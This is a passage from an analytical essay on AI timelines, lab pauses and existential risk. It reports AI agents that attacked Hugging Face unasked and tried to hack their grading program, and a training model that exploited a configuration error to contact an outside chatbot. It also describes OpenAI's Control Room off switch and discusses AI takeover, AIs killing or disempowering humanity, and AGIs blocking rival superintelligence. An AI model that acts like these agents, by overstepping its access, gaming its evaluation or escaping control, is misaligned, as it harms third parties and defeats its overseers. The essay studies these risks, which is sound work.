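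OpenAI favours basing the thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, together with other tests. At the first threshold, developers would mainly have to show that people can still monitor the model. Such thresholds might help keep takeoff slow. OpenAI doesn't repeat its earlier preference for short timelines.

### What the companies stopped in 2026

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Nobody had asked the agents to attack it, and they also tried to hack the program grading their performance. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited this incident and early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its own safety framework. OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources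 to safety, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. According to OpenAI's later post *Path to Astra*, the company stopped training aimed at deployment for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August.

OpenAI paused again in September, after a model in training exploited a configuration error and contacted an outside chatbot. This time the pause covered the training and evaluation of its most capable models, and the company says it came "at a real competitive cost". Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's Russian-language article *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. The Press Trust of India dated the incident to 20 September, so the pause lasted eleven days at most.

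OpenAI has since built a small off switch. Every research job has an identifier in a system called Control Room, and the software running a model must get the system's permission before producing an answer. Staff, or another model that monitors the work, can withdraw permission, and the job stops within 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down, all models used for frontier research stop until it is working again. The Insider reports that OpenAI also checks continually for models running outside the system. An international off switch would need similar checks, but on computers whose owners might not cooperate.

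Amodei made the best-known call for a slowdown in September. He thought pausing AI made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He compared studying the dangers with those models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He argued that current models are so informative that "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for alignment.

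Amodei called this "pacing the frontier". He wanted companies to admit outside evaluators, democratic countries to coordinate on safety standards and the rate of progress, and governments to seek agreements with authoritarian states where they could check compliance. He stressed that pacing doesn't mean halting training or technical progress. In November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He said that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes developers can make it safe.

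Anthropic had by then postponed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, for its next flagship model. Unlike OpenAI's pauses, this one did not follow an accident. It lasts at least six weeks, from November to January, and Anthropic may extend it if safety work is going too slowly. The company moved dozens of engineers to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees will follow, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Smaller experiments continue and will make up for part of the delay.

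Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Amodei recommends that a future law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure from competitors and investors. It also reports that METR, which evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic's models are improving nearly twice as fast with the help of AI.

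The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He first thought Amodei was suggesting 50 km/h, but after reading about the 14 days he revised this to 85. He thinks the driver has to stop. As an optimistic case, Häggström supposes that Anthropic's models go through six more generations between the start of full self-improvement and some far higher level of capability. Six waits of 14 days would add up to 12 weeks. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months, roughly the year or two that Amodei hopes for, though the real delay would be shorter if other work continued during the waits.

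The following table sets these measures beside the longer delays that other people think humanity needs.

| Measure or proposal | What would stop | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Training aimed at deployment | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | At most 11 days |
| Anthropic, from November 2026 | Pretraining of its next flagship model | At least six weeks |
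| Amodei's hope | Nothing completely; progress would slow | One or two years |
| Greenblatt's most cautious plan | Rapid progress towards superintelligence | Ten years |
| MIRI | Development of superintelligence | Possibly several generations |
| Nesov | Creation of AGI | Perhaps 1,000 years |

Thirty years is about 260 times as long as Anthropic's six weeks. Even Amodei's two years would not produce a long timeline if AGI would otherwise arrive in 2030. He and MIRI differ largely because of what each expects to learn from current models. Two years of intensive work might be enough if lessons from those models carry over to much stronger ones, but otherwise two more years of similar experiments will not solve the problem.

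### What governments did

The American government refused to slow down. In September, President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. In November, he said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports, although he added that the technology needs watching.

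The United States and China agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The US Treasury secretary said that Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at their November meeting in China that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA notes that the two governments left this out of their written statements. Neither step restricts the training of more capable models. A working channel for reporting accidents could still help later negotiators, since each side would need a way to raise suspected violations.

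Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a bill to permanently outlaw superintelligent AI (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026), and Representative Yassamin Ansari has called for an urgent pause. A US ban would stop companies in the country that currently leads, which might delay superintelligence by years. MIRI's argument implies that the ban would still fail eventually unless other countries adopted it.

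Britain's AI Security Institute told the government that current safety techniques have serious limitations and that there is "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Britain has the most ambitious diplomatic plan. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20, a group of the largest economies, to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI in November 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists the compact's four aims, which do not include a halt: human control of AI systems, openness about risks and incidents, independent assessment, and benefits for the public.

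Even this will be hard to agree on. enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of Politico's reporting, describes British officials caught between an American government that resists international regulation and increasingly grim warnings from AI companies. The officials don't expect Burnham to make a substantial move when he takes over the G20 presidency in Miami in December. One official suggested something like a coalition of the willing. Such a coalition could set useful standards, but it would leave the least willing countries free to continue.

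Inspection would also need far larger institutions. Amodei suggests that an agency such as America's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence could set the capability thresholds. The centre receives about $10 million a year, an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

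### Whether a long pause came closer

The events of 2026 showed that leading companies will stop valuable work when frightened enough. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and did little economic damage, yet it contributed to a weeks-long pause and to Amodei's change of mind. A much worse accident might persuade governments to impose a longer pause. Control Room and the outside evaluators are early versions of tools that an international agreement would need.

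But OpenAI restarted training after fixing particular weaknesses, and Anthropic will restart when it is satisfied with its own progress. MIRI would restart only when scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe, a condition that no company has accepted. No company's pause required a competitor to stop, and OpenAI complains that it makes these decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. His answer would show whether he objects mainly to losing the race or to stopping at all.

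A coordinated slowdown of a year or so now looks more likely than it did before the summer of 2026. A pause of decades still looks unlikely, because the United States rejects international limits and no plan with government support includes a halt. Even a small chance of a long pause can matter to someone who expects early AGI to go very badly. Suppose governments have a 5% chance of sustaining one, and half of the resulting futures end well. Those good futures make up 2.5% of all futures, more than the 1.4% that short timelines contributed in the opening section's illustration. For a forecaster who gives early AGI an even chance of going well, the same 2.5% would be a small part of the total chance of a good outcome.

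## Waiting for AGI while other dangers persist

Whether a treaty halts AI or a shortage of ideas keeps AGI decades away, the dangers from nuclear weapons and engineered diseases remain. In each extra year before AGI, a war, a pandemic or the collapse of civilisation could ruin humanity's future. How long it makes sense to wait depends on how large these dangers are and how quickly the danger from AI shrinks.

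### State risk and transition risk

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) compares the state risk that builds up during the wait with the transition risk of creating superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew this distinction in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, though he calls transition risk "step risk". McAleese assumes that superintelligence would end the build-up of state risk whether or not it was aligned, because a misaligned one would cause a catastrophe itself and an aligned one would be powerful enough to prevent all others.

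McAleese guessed that a superintelligence created in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. He thought the risk might be 90% or more if nobody had ever worked on alignment, and the philosopher Toby Ord had estimated 10% for the whole century, assuming humanity would make a serious effort. McAleese chose a number in between. He expected each further year of alignment research to reduce the risk by about one percentage point, so the problem would take about 50 years to solve. By these estimates, a year's delay is worthwhile if it adds less than about one percentage point of risk from everything else.

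By that test, the familiar dangers are no reason to hurry AGI. McAleese uses Ord's estimates, which put the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at about 1 in 1,000 per century. The figure for climate change is similar, and all natural risks together come to about 1 in 10,000. These numbers are low because they cover only disasters from which humanity never recovers.

New technologies worry McAleese more. So far only a few governments have been able to build nuclear weapons, but synthetic biology might one day let almost anyone cause an existential catastrophe. Without an aligned superintelligence, preventing that might take universal surveillance or much better global cooperation. He considers this the best argument for hurrying to build AGI.

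A reader of the paper doubted that AI risk would fall linearly. The reader argued that researchers solve the easiest problems first, so reducing the risk from 2% to 1% should take much longer than reducing it from 50% to 49%. McAleese had assumed that more people would join the field and that the systems they studied would increasingly resemble the first superintelligence, which together would make up for the slowdown. He conceded that he might have underestimated the diminishing returns.

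How long to wait depends partly on how the risk declines. With McAleese's straight-line decline, the fiftieth year of waiting removes as much risk as the first. If the risk instead shrinks by the same proportion each year, falling to about 37% of its previous level every 20 years, the first year removes 2.4 percentage points and the fiftieth only 0.2.

### When waiting stops helping

Suppose that dangers other than AI cause an existential catastrophe at a constant rate r per year, and let a(T) be the chance that AI causes one if AGI arrives after T years. Humanity has to get through the wait and then through the arrival of AGI, so its chance of surviving both is

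S(T) = e^(−rT) × (1 − a(T)).

The first factor shrinks as the wait gets longer, and the second grows as AI becomes safer. Taking the logarithm and differentiating gives

d ln S/dT = −r + [−a′(T) / (1 − a(T))],

where −a′(T) is the speed at which AI risk is falling. Another year of waiting improves the odds as long as the term in brackets is larger than r. The best time for AGI to arrive is therefore when

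−a′(T) / (1 − a(T)) = r.

Waiting helps if the proportional yearly growth in the chance that AGI goes well exceeds the yearly risk from other dangers. For example, if that chance rises from 60% to 60.6% in a year, it has grown by 1%, so waiting helps if the other dangers are below 1% a year.

This slightly changes McAleese's rule. He weighed a one-percentage-point drop in AI risk against an equal rise in all other risk. But if AI would ruin half of all futures anyway, a pandemic can prevent a good outcome only in the other half. With his numbers, waiting helps at first if other dangers are below 2% a year, and this limit falls to 1% by the fiftieth year.

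The next table shows four hypothetical cases. In each, the part of AI risk that research can remove shrinks to about 37% of its previous level every 20 years.

| AI risk | Other dangers, per year | Best wait | AI risk on arrival | Survival with the best wait | Survival with no wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts at 50%, falls towards zero | 0.2% | 51 years | 4% | 87% | 50% |
| Starts at 50%, falls towards zero | 2% | 11 years | 29% | 57% | 50% |
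| Starts at 50%, falls towards 40% | 0.2% | 29 years | 42% | 54% | 50% |
| Starts at 60%, falls towards 50% | 0.2% | 33 years | 52% | 45% | 40% |

An annual risk of 0.2% from other dangers is slightly higher than Forethought's estimates imply. At that rate, a long wait is very valuable if research can remove nearly all the danger from AI. Waiting somewhat too long does little harm, since humanity has an 82% chance of surviving the other dangers for 100 years, but its chance of surviving them for 1,000 years is only 14%. If the other dangers are ten times as large, the best wait falls to 11 years. Above 5% a year, humanity shouldn't wait at all.

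In the last two cases, research can't remove most of the risk, perhaps because some developers will ignore its results. Waiting about three decades is still the best choice, but it adds only four or five percentage points to the chance of survival. In the last case, humanity is still more likely to fail than survive even if it waits that long. Most long-timeline futures can therefore end badly even if delay is a good idea. When waiting helps this little, AGI comes late in most good outcomes only if it was likely to come late anyway.

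The formula leaves out disasters from which humanity recovers. A nuclear war might kill billions and delay AGI by decades without ending civilisation. It would affect the outcome mainly through a(T). In the first case, AI risk has fallen to 18% after 20 years. If a war then destroyed half of that progress by scattering researchers and ruining institutions, the risk would rise back to 34%.

McAleese's reader also questioned whether an aligned superintelligence would eliminate every other danger. If it only cut the risk from those dangers from 0.2% a year to 0.1%, each year of delay would add half as much avoidable risk, and the best wait in the first case would rise from 51 to about 65 years.

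### The danger from AI that already exists

AI can also be a state risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) separates the danger of operating the current model, which accumulates every month, from the danger of building a stronger one. During a pause, the second danger stops but the first continues. Slowing development without halting it spreads the same steps over more months, so it helps only if researchers use the time to make AI safer.

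The central unknown in Gan's model is how much safety a month of research produces, which nobody has measured. Gan fits the model to judgments by Kokotajlo's group, including a 75% chance that humans irreversibly lose control of AI during an 18-month takeoff at full speed. In one alternative, a developer first spends all its computing power on safety research. It then follows the original development schedule, up to a year late, and keeps putting spare computing power into safety. In the model, this lowers the risk to 8%, even if safety research is somewhat less productive than the group's judgments suggest.

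On these assumptions, a delay of about a year removes more risk than McAleese expected 50 years to remove. If Gan's scenario is right, waiting several decades mostly adds exposure to other dangers. But the scenario assumes that a developer devoting all its computing power to safety can halve the danger from AGI roughly every three months. If safety research is much less productive, a year's delay may achieve little.

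### Faster growth and total risk

Economists have studied a broader version of the problem, in which all technology speeds up or slows down together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that faster progress often makes humanity safer in the long run, even if it makes the next few years more dangerous.

In their basic model, the yearly danger δ depends only on the level of technology, A. Adding up the danger over all future years gives the cumulative risk X, and the chance that humanity never suffers an existential catastrophe is e^(−X). The sum can also run over levels of technology instead of years:

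X = ∫ δ(A) / v(A) dA,

where v(A) is the speed of progress at level A. Each level adds its yearly danger multiplied by the time humanity spends there, so moving through a dangerous range faster lowers the total. For example, 50 years at 0.5% a year leave a 78% chance of survival, while getting through the same range in 25 years leaves 88%. Permanent stagnation is the worst choice in this model, because any constant danger, however small, eventually destroys humanity.

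The result holds only if the danger eventually falls far enough for X to be finite. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that this might happen because technology can provide protection, as vaccines do, and because wealth can make people more willing to pay for safety. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and the future they could lose becomes more valuable. Danger may therefore first rise with technology and then fall. They call this pattern an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a curve economists use to describe how some problems worsen and then improve as a country grows richer. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the trade-off as one in which each year may be more dangerous, but there are fewer dangerous years before society can afford to concentrate on safety.

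The philosopher David Thorstad finds the arguments for such a temporary period of danger, including the one from the Kuznets curve, unconvincing, according to a forum *Summary* of his paper *High Risk, Low Reward*. If the danger never falls far enough, X is infinite and a temporary acceleration doesn't change whether humanity eventually fails.

The argument for speed also weakens if safety improves at a fixed pace however fast technology advances. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which the yearly danger is A/(1 + t)², where A is the level of technology and t is time. If technology grows like the square root of 1 + t, the cumulative risk is 2 and humanity has a 14% chance of surviving forever. If it grows like (1 + t)^1.5, the cumulative risk is infinite and catastrophe is certain. Yudkowsky's theory of safety, which takes 30 years to develop however many people work on it, would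 create much the same problem for AI.

Transition risk also changes the result. Trammell and Aschenbrenner model it by multiplying the danger by the speed of progress raised to a power ζ (zeta), so if safety policy stays the same, the effect of doubling the speed depends on ζ.

| ζ | Meaning | Cumulative risk at double speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Danger comes only from technology that already exists | Halves |
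| 1 | Each discovery carries a fixed risk, whenever it happens | Stays the same |
| 2 | Discoveries are more dangerous when they come close together | Doubles |

A reader of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum post about an early draft, used Bostrom's urn to describe the middle case. Each new technology is a ball drawn from the urn, and a black ball destroys civilisation. Drawing faster brings the black ball sooner but doesn't make it more likely to be drawn eventually.

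Real growth probably involves both kinds of risk. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), an essay for business executives, quotes the paper's conclusion that hurried experiments can put a limit on the safest rate of growth, but that this rate stays above zero as long as any state risk exists. In the December 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner say this rate "may easily be high". A government that expects a richer future can also choose to spend more on safety, and this may reduce risk by more than faster growth adds, even when ζ is above 1. An earlier version, Aschenbrenner and Trammell (2024), concluded that acceleration raises total risk only if policy fails badly enough or acceleration adds enough danger.

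Both exceptions could easily apply to AGI. Most of the danger discussed so far comes from creating it, and competing companies behave very differently from the model's single planner, who sets safety policy for everyone. The paper is a better argument against letting the whole economy stagnate than against delaying AGI. A government could slow AI while speeding up work on vaccines and the detection of new diseases, an approach known as differential technological development. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* suggests that several years of this approach could be quite valuable if transformative AI might come soon.

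### The best date for people alive today

Waiting is much worse if only people alive today count. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) deliberately takes this view and leaves future generations to later work. Bostrom compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, since everyone alive today will die fairly soon without radically better medicine.

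He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would lower death rates to those of healthy 20-year-olds. Life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years. If the only choice is between launching superintelligence now and never launching it, launching gives people longer lives on average when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, where x is the chance that it kills everyone. This holds for any x below about 97%. The threshold depends heavily on how much life superintelligence adds, and falls to 33% if it adds only 20 years.

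Bostrom also calculates how long to wait if AI becomes safer over time. People with 40 years left to live die at a rate of about 2.5% a year, and this rate replaces r from the survival formula in his calculation. If AI risk starts at 50% and falls as in the first invented case, the best wait is a little under nine years, and the risk at launch is 32%. Minimising existential risk, with other dangers at 0.2% a year, gave a wait of 51 years and a risk at launch of 4%. The two calculations differ almost entirely in what they count as the harm from waiting.

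The delays Bostrom favours usually last less than ten years. They get much longer only when AI starts out very dangerous and research makes it safer at an intermediate pace. If research makes almost no difference, waiting only means that more people die before AGI arrives. He expects safety research to advance fastest just after AGI is built, because researchers can then study the real system and use its help. He therefore recommends moving quickly towards AGI and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, a strategy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

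Better medicine could make people more willing to wait for AGI. Bostrom imagines that doctors find a way to slow age-related decline by 90% within five years, without help from AGI. Most people alive could then expect to live another 50 years, and it might make sense to wait that long. He thinks such breakthroughs are more plausible if AGI is several decades away, so a long wait might become less harmful as it goes on. But he also worries that the wait might never end. If the people in charge are always young and healthy enough to prefer waiting, each new group may postpone the launch again.

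Bostrom counts deaths rather than looking for the date that minimises existential risk, so his 97% figure is little evidence about whether long timelines end well. By his measure, a future in which AI keeps everybody healthy for centuries but permanently powerless would be a success. Critics objected that people alive today also care about their descendants and about humanity's survival, which a sum of their own years of life leaves out. Bostrom's reasoning might also have led any earlier generation to risk the lives of everyone who came later for a small chance of immortality.

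### Whether a world that can pause AI can contain its other dangers

Nesov rejects the idea that other dangers are a reason to hurry. In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, he argues that nearly all existential risks over the next thousand years are man-made, and that preventing them might be no harder than sustaining a pause on AI. A world that can sustain the pause can therefore probably prevent the other risks too. In the survival formula, r is lower in worlds where a pause lasts than in the average world.

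Suppose that half of all possible worlds coordinate well and face a 0.1% annual risk from other dangers, while the other half coordinate badly and face a 1% risk, for an average of 0.55%. Suppose also that worlds that coordinate well have a 40% chance of sustaining a fifty-year pause, and those that coordinate badly have a 5% chance. Among the worlds that sustain the pause, 89% coordinate well, and the average risk from other dangers is only 0.2% a year. With AI risk as in the first case of the earlier table, using this lower average lengthens the best wait from about 32 years to 51. Someone who argues against a pause using the average for all worlds therefore overestimates the risk from other dangers during a lasting pause.

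A pause in AGI development is better evidence that the world can manage some dangers than others. Two governments that inspect each other's data centres for decades are probably also less likely to fight a nuclear war. But a short pause involves watching a few chip factories and very large data centres, which shows little about whether anyone could stop a small group from making a disease in an ordinary laboratory. A long pause is better evidence because, as algorithms improve, governments would have to find AI projects that use only a few dozen chips, and a state able to do that could probably monitor biology laboratories as well. Such a state would also have more power to oppress its own people, so the pauses that best support Nesov's argument carry the greatest risk of tyranny.

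Over a wait as extreme as Nesov's thousand years, Ord's estimate implies only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of existential catastrophe from natural risks. At Ord's rates for nuclear war and climate change, humanity would also have a better than 95% chance of surviving both. But to have even a 50% chance of surviving all dangers, humanity must keep the total risk below about 0.07% a year, and new weapons or engineered diseases could easily push it higher. Dozens of generations of leaders would have to control technologies that nobody has invented yet.

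A pause that fails early is no evidence that the world can cooperate, but it also adds few years of exposure to other dangers. Nesov's reply is much weaker when nobody chose the delay. If AGI is late because researchers lack ideas, or because a war destroyed the chip factories, humanity spends the same decades exposed to engineered pandemics without having shown that it can cooperate to prevent them.

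## Human-level AI soon, superintelligence much later

AI systems might also choose to delay superintelligence. In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, Nesov describes a future in which companies build AGI within a few years, but the first AGIs hold back superintelligence, perhaps for decades, because it would endanger them too. This counts as a short timeline because AGI comes early, even if superintelligence doesn't follow until 2065. Nesov thinks humanity would probably survive this future but still lose almost everything it could have had.

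### Why AGIs might stop at AGI

The first AGIs would transform the world even if they were no smarter than the smartest people, because they would think faster, copy themselves easily, and combine in a single mind what thousands of copies had learned. Nesov points out that these AGIs would face their own alignment problem if they built superintelligence, which many people expect them to do quickly. A much stronger mind with different goals could take away whatever they value. As AGIs became smarter and saner than people, they might take this danger more seriously than the companies that made them did.

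AGIs would need power to stop everyone else from building superintelligence. Nesov imagines companies recklessly building ever smarter AGIs while society hands over increasing control, until some factions of AGIs are influential enough to impose a lasting pause. If aligning superintelligence is very hard, it might take even AGIs decades. If it is easy, they will build superintelligence soon, to serve either humanity or themselves. A reckless company might also build it before anyone can impose a pause. A long delay therefore requires that alignment be hard and that cautious AGIs gain influence in time.

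One commenter on the essay thought such a pause unlikely and expected "any AGI worth the name" to be accelerationist. Many people would rather keep their own values than defer to a wiser successor, but the commenter saw no reason to expect AIs to share that preference. Some AIs might build a successor whenever someone told them to, and current models already speed up work on the next ones. But an AGI doesn't need a sense of self to be cautious. If it cares about human health, for example, a superintelligence that doesn't is a threat to its goal.

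The AGIs also needn't all agree, as long as the cautious ones can restrain the others. The cautious AGIs would then have to deal with secret projects and improving algorithms, as governments would. Thousands of copies of them could monitor data centres and read code around the clock, but the secret projects would have AGIs too.

### What happens to human influence during the delay

If governments impose a pause, people can use it to work towards a superintelligence that serves them. In Nesov's scenario, AGIs do much of the research, and they need a superintelligence that is safe for themselves. It will be safe for humans as well only if the AGIs care about humans or have made a bargain with them.

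Meanwhile, humans could lose influence through conflict. Without superintelligence, the AGIs have no overwhelming advantage over people who have AGIs of their own, and they can't quickly gain one without taking the risk they fear. So the two sides might fight, and the AGIs' speed and ability to copy themselves would help them win. People might also give up control peacefully to AGIs that work for them. If AGIs took over a tenth of the remaining human influence each year, people would have about 4% left after 30 years.

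Nesov also sees an opportunity for humanity, which might secure a larger share of the future if it bargains before AIs have an overwhelming advantage. The AGIs' research might make a bargain more reliable, because a superintelligence aligned with them would keep their promises if they still wanted it to. But humans would have the most bargaining power in the first few years, when AGIs might still look like ordinary products and few people would see a need for a treaty with them.

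### Why humanity might survive without power

Nesov's case for human survival is that a mature superintelligence would have to give up very little to keep people alive. People often let species die out because protecting them takes knowledge and coordination, and gets in the way of other plans. A mature superintelligence would have the knowledge and organisation, so its only significant sacrifice would be the matter and energy it set aside for humans. It would also gain nothing by treating them badly. Farm animals suffer because people want their meat, milk and eggs, but a mature superintelligence would have no use for human labour or bodies.

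Slight concern for humans would then be enough. Nesov compares it to how people might feel about a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. Most people probably wouldn't want it to die out if they could preserve it safely while giving up almost nothing. AIs might acquire similar concern from human writing, or from the training that makes chatbots behave as people prefer. The delay might help, because AGIs that waited until they could align superintelligence would be more likely to pass this concern on to it. The AIs would also have to keep their values from drifting afterwards, which Nesov thinks competent, well-coordinated AIs could do.

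A superintelligence that cared only slightly about humanity would not give it much power, because even a superintelligence can't create more matter. Jessica Taylor's essay *On Eating the Sun* notes that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years of Earth. It also cites the physicist Seth Lloyd's finding that a computer's maximum speed is proportional to its energy, most of which is in its mass. An AI that gives humanity a star therefore loses the computing it could have done with that star, however advanced its technology is.

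Nesov puts the number of reachable galaxies at about 4 billion. If each has 100 billion stars and humanity keeps one star system, its share is 1 in 400 billion billion. The same share of the world economy would be worth less than a millionth of a dollar a year. One star would still be plenty for people as they are now, since the Sun gives off enough energy to power about 4 trillion trillion human bodies at 100 watts each. The limit would matter only to those who wanted to grow far beyond that.

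One of Nesov's readers asked why an intelligent being should always want more, when many human traditions value restraint. Another answered that greedy AIs would outcompete the rest unless all AIs coordinated. A third pointed out that the heads of the largest companies are generally less ruthless than warlords, so the greediest don't always win. Someone replied that companies operate under laws and states. So humans might keep more if AIs developed something like law among themselves, though that law might not give humans a large share.

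### Whether AIs would pay even a tiny cost

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky argues against the idea that AIs will leave Earth alone because space is so large. Earth receives about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light. A superintelligence that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would have to give up that fraction to keep Earth lit. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, and Arnault doesn't give $77 to anyone who asks just because he would hardly notice the loss.

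Humans also couldn't count on being able to pay for the sunlight. Economists have shown that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, but Yudkowsky points out that this doesn't guarantee the weaker side can earn enough to live on. Horses could still work after cars arrived, for example, but their work wasn't always worth the cost of feeding them. A superintelligence could probably use the sunlight to produce more than humans could offer in return.

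This objection to Nesov is weaker than it seems. Yudkowsky says that nearly everything in his example depends on whether Arnault wants to spend the money. If a superintelligence did want to preserve humanity, it could keep all living human bodies going with 800 gigawatts, which is a few millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Nesov accepts that his argument fails if AIs don't care about humans at all. So the two disagree mainly about whether AIs will care, since both think that keeping humans alive would take few resources.

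A reader of Nesov's essay still found the comparison convincing, because people have often failed to protect other species and indigenous peoples. Nesov replied that billionaires can't afford to solve every problem of a given kind, whereas humanity as a whole would be an unusually prominent cause and would need few resources. The reader wondered whether humanity might matter as little to a superintelligence as one stranger does to a billionaire. Yudkowsky notes that if Arnault gave $77 to causes at random, he would run out of money before funding three billion of them, so any particular cause would probably get nothing. But AIs that humans created and trained on human writing would not choose at random.

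Nate Soares of MIRI argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an indifferent AI would kill everyone. It could burn living things for energy, or let Earth freeze while it used the Sun. It might also kill humans to stop them from building a rival superintelligence. Another participant in the discussion replied that assigning several superintelligent guards to each person would take few resources compared with keeping that person alive.

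Christiano's main reply to Soares was that the AI might not be indifferent to human survival. He guessed that killing humans would increase an AI's resources by only a billionth to a trillionth. A trillionth of humanity's yearly income is about $100, and people spend far more than that on causes they hardly care about. So Christiano thought a tiny preference for or against human survival would probably determine whether the AI killed people. He put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%, and criticised Soares for treating it as nearly certain.

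Soares thinks that making an AI care even slightly about humans, and keep caring as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as aligning it completely. An AI might also care about something like humans and replace them with a version it preferred. Similarly, people who preserve nature might change it to suit their tastes, for example by ending wild animals' suffering. Nesov's argument therefore works only if AIs care about actual people, or at least about what those people want to become.

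### How narrow the middle outcome is

The commenter who expected AGIs to accelerate also called Nesov's balance very fragile, because permanent disempowerment falls in a narrow range between extinction and a good outcome. Humans would die out if they were slightly less valuable to the AIs than other uses of the same resources, and the AIs would share real power with them if they were slightly more valuable.

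Whether this is right depends on how an AI values each additional bit of what it gives humanity. Let h be humanity's share of all resources and w the strength of the AI's concern, and suppose that the AI maximises

(1 − h) + w × h.

The AI gives humanity nothing if w is below 1 and everything if w is above 1, so its choice is as fragile as the commenter says. But suppose that the first resources matter most because they keep people alive, and that further resources matter less and less. The AI might then maximise

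(1 − h) + w × ln(1 + h/c),

where c is roughly the share that humans need for a basic existence. As long as w is above c, the AI gives humanity the share h = w − c. If c is a trillionth, a concern of a billionth gives humanity almost a billionth of all resources. In the earlier illustration, that would be about four galaxies, which is still a tiny share. Concern could be anywhere between a trillionth and about a hundredth, a ten-billion-fold range, and humanity would survive with at most about 1%.

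People usually value survival in the second way. Many would give a little to save a species from extinction without wanting it to cover the planet. If AIs acquire their concern from people, many different degrees of concern could lead to disempowerment. But nobody has shown that a superintelligence's values would have this form, and if w is below c, humans still get nothing.

### The years before preservation becomes cheap

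The argument is that a mature superintelligence would need few resources to keep humanity alive. Another commenter objected that an earlier or more impatient AI might turn the biosphere into computers before it could save anyone so easily. Nesov agreed that the AIs must decide to preserve humanity while something is left to preserve, and suggested that they might digitise everyone and rebuild their bodies later. An AI that wanted to use even fewer resources could kill everybody and later restart humanity from genetic data and cultural records. Nesov says that this would still preserve "the future of humanity", by which he means all later minds and developments that originate in human civilisation. His estimate of the risk of extinction may therefore leave out some futures in which everyone alive dies.

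Christiano expected the pollution and climate damage from very rapid industrial growth to be a greater danger to humans than an AI that blocked out the Sun. He guessed that keeping Earth livable would delay the AIs by closer to a month than a year. Nesov estimates that the expansion of the universe puts one more galaxy out of reach every few years. If it is one every three years, a month's delay would put about a thirty-sixth of a galaxy out of reach on average, or seven trillionths of the total. This agrees with Christiano's estimate of how little an AI would gain by killing humans.

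But a month's delay could be a serious disadvantage for an AI at war. If several AIs are fighting for control, being a few days faster might win one of them a much larger share of the resources, even though it adds almost nothing to the total. Christiano thought this kind of conflict was the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. Weak AIs might also kill people to carry out a threat, or because they had no safer way to control them.

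The delay Nesov describes gives AGIs time to make a superintelligence that shares whatever concern for humans they have, but it also prolongs the period when AIs are weak enough to see humans as a threat. Suppose a hurried superintelligence has a 40% chance of killing everyone, and one built after 30 years of careful research has a 10% chance. Waiting makes survival more likely if the risk of a war that kills everyone is below about 1.35% a year. Even then, the 30 years may leave humans with less power than they had at the start.

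### Whether a comfortable, limited humanity is a bad outcome

People disagree about how much humanity would lose if it survived but was disempowered. In *Levels of Doom*, Nesov observes that many people today feel both powerless and content. They may therefore see little difference between disempowerment and a very good future. A shop assistant in Lisbon, for example, has almost no influence over the world's future, but few people would call her life a catastrophe.

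Matthew Barnett made a historical case for this view in a comment on *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, 2025). He suggested that a gradual, peaceful loss of human power could be good from an impartial point of view. Groups often lose relative power as economies grow. For example, the aristocracy lost influence after the industrial revolution, and people don't generally regret it.

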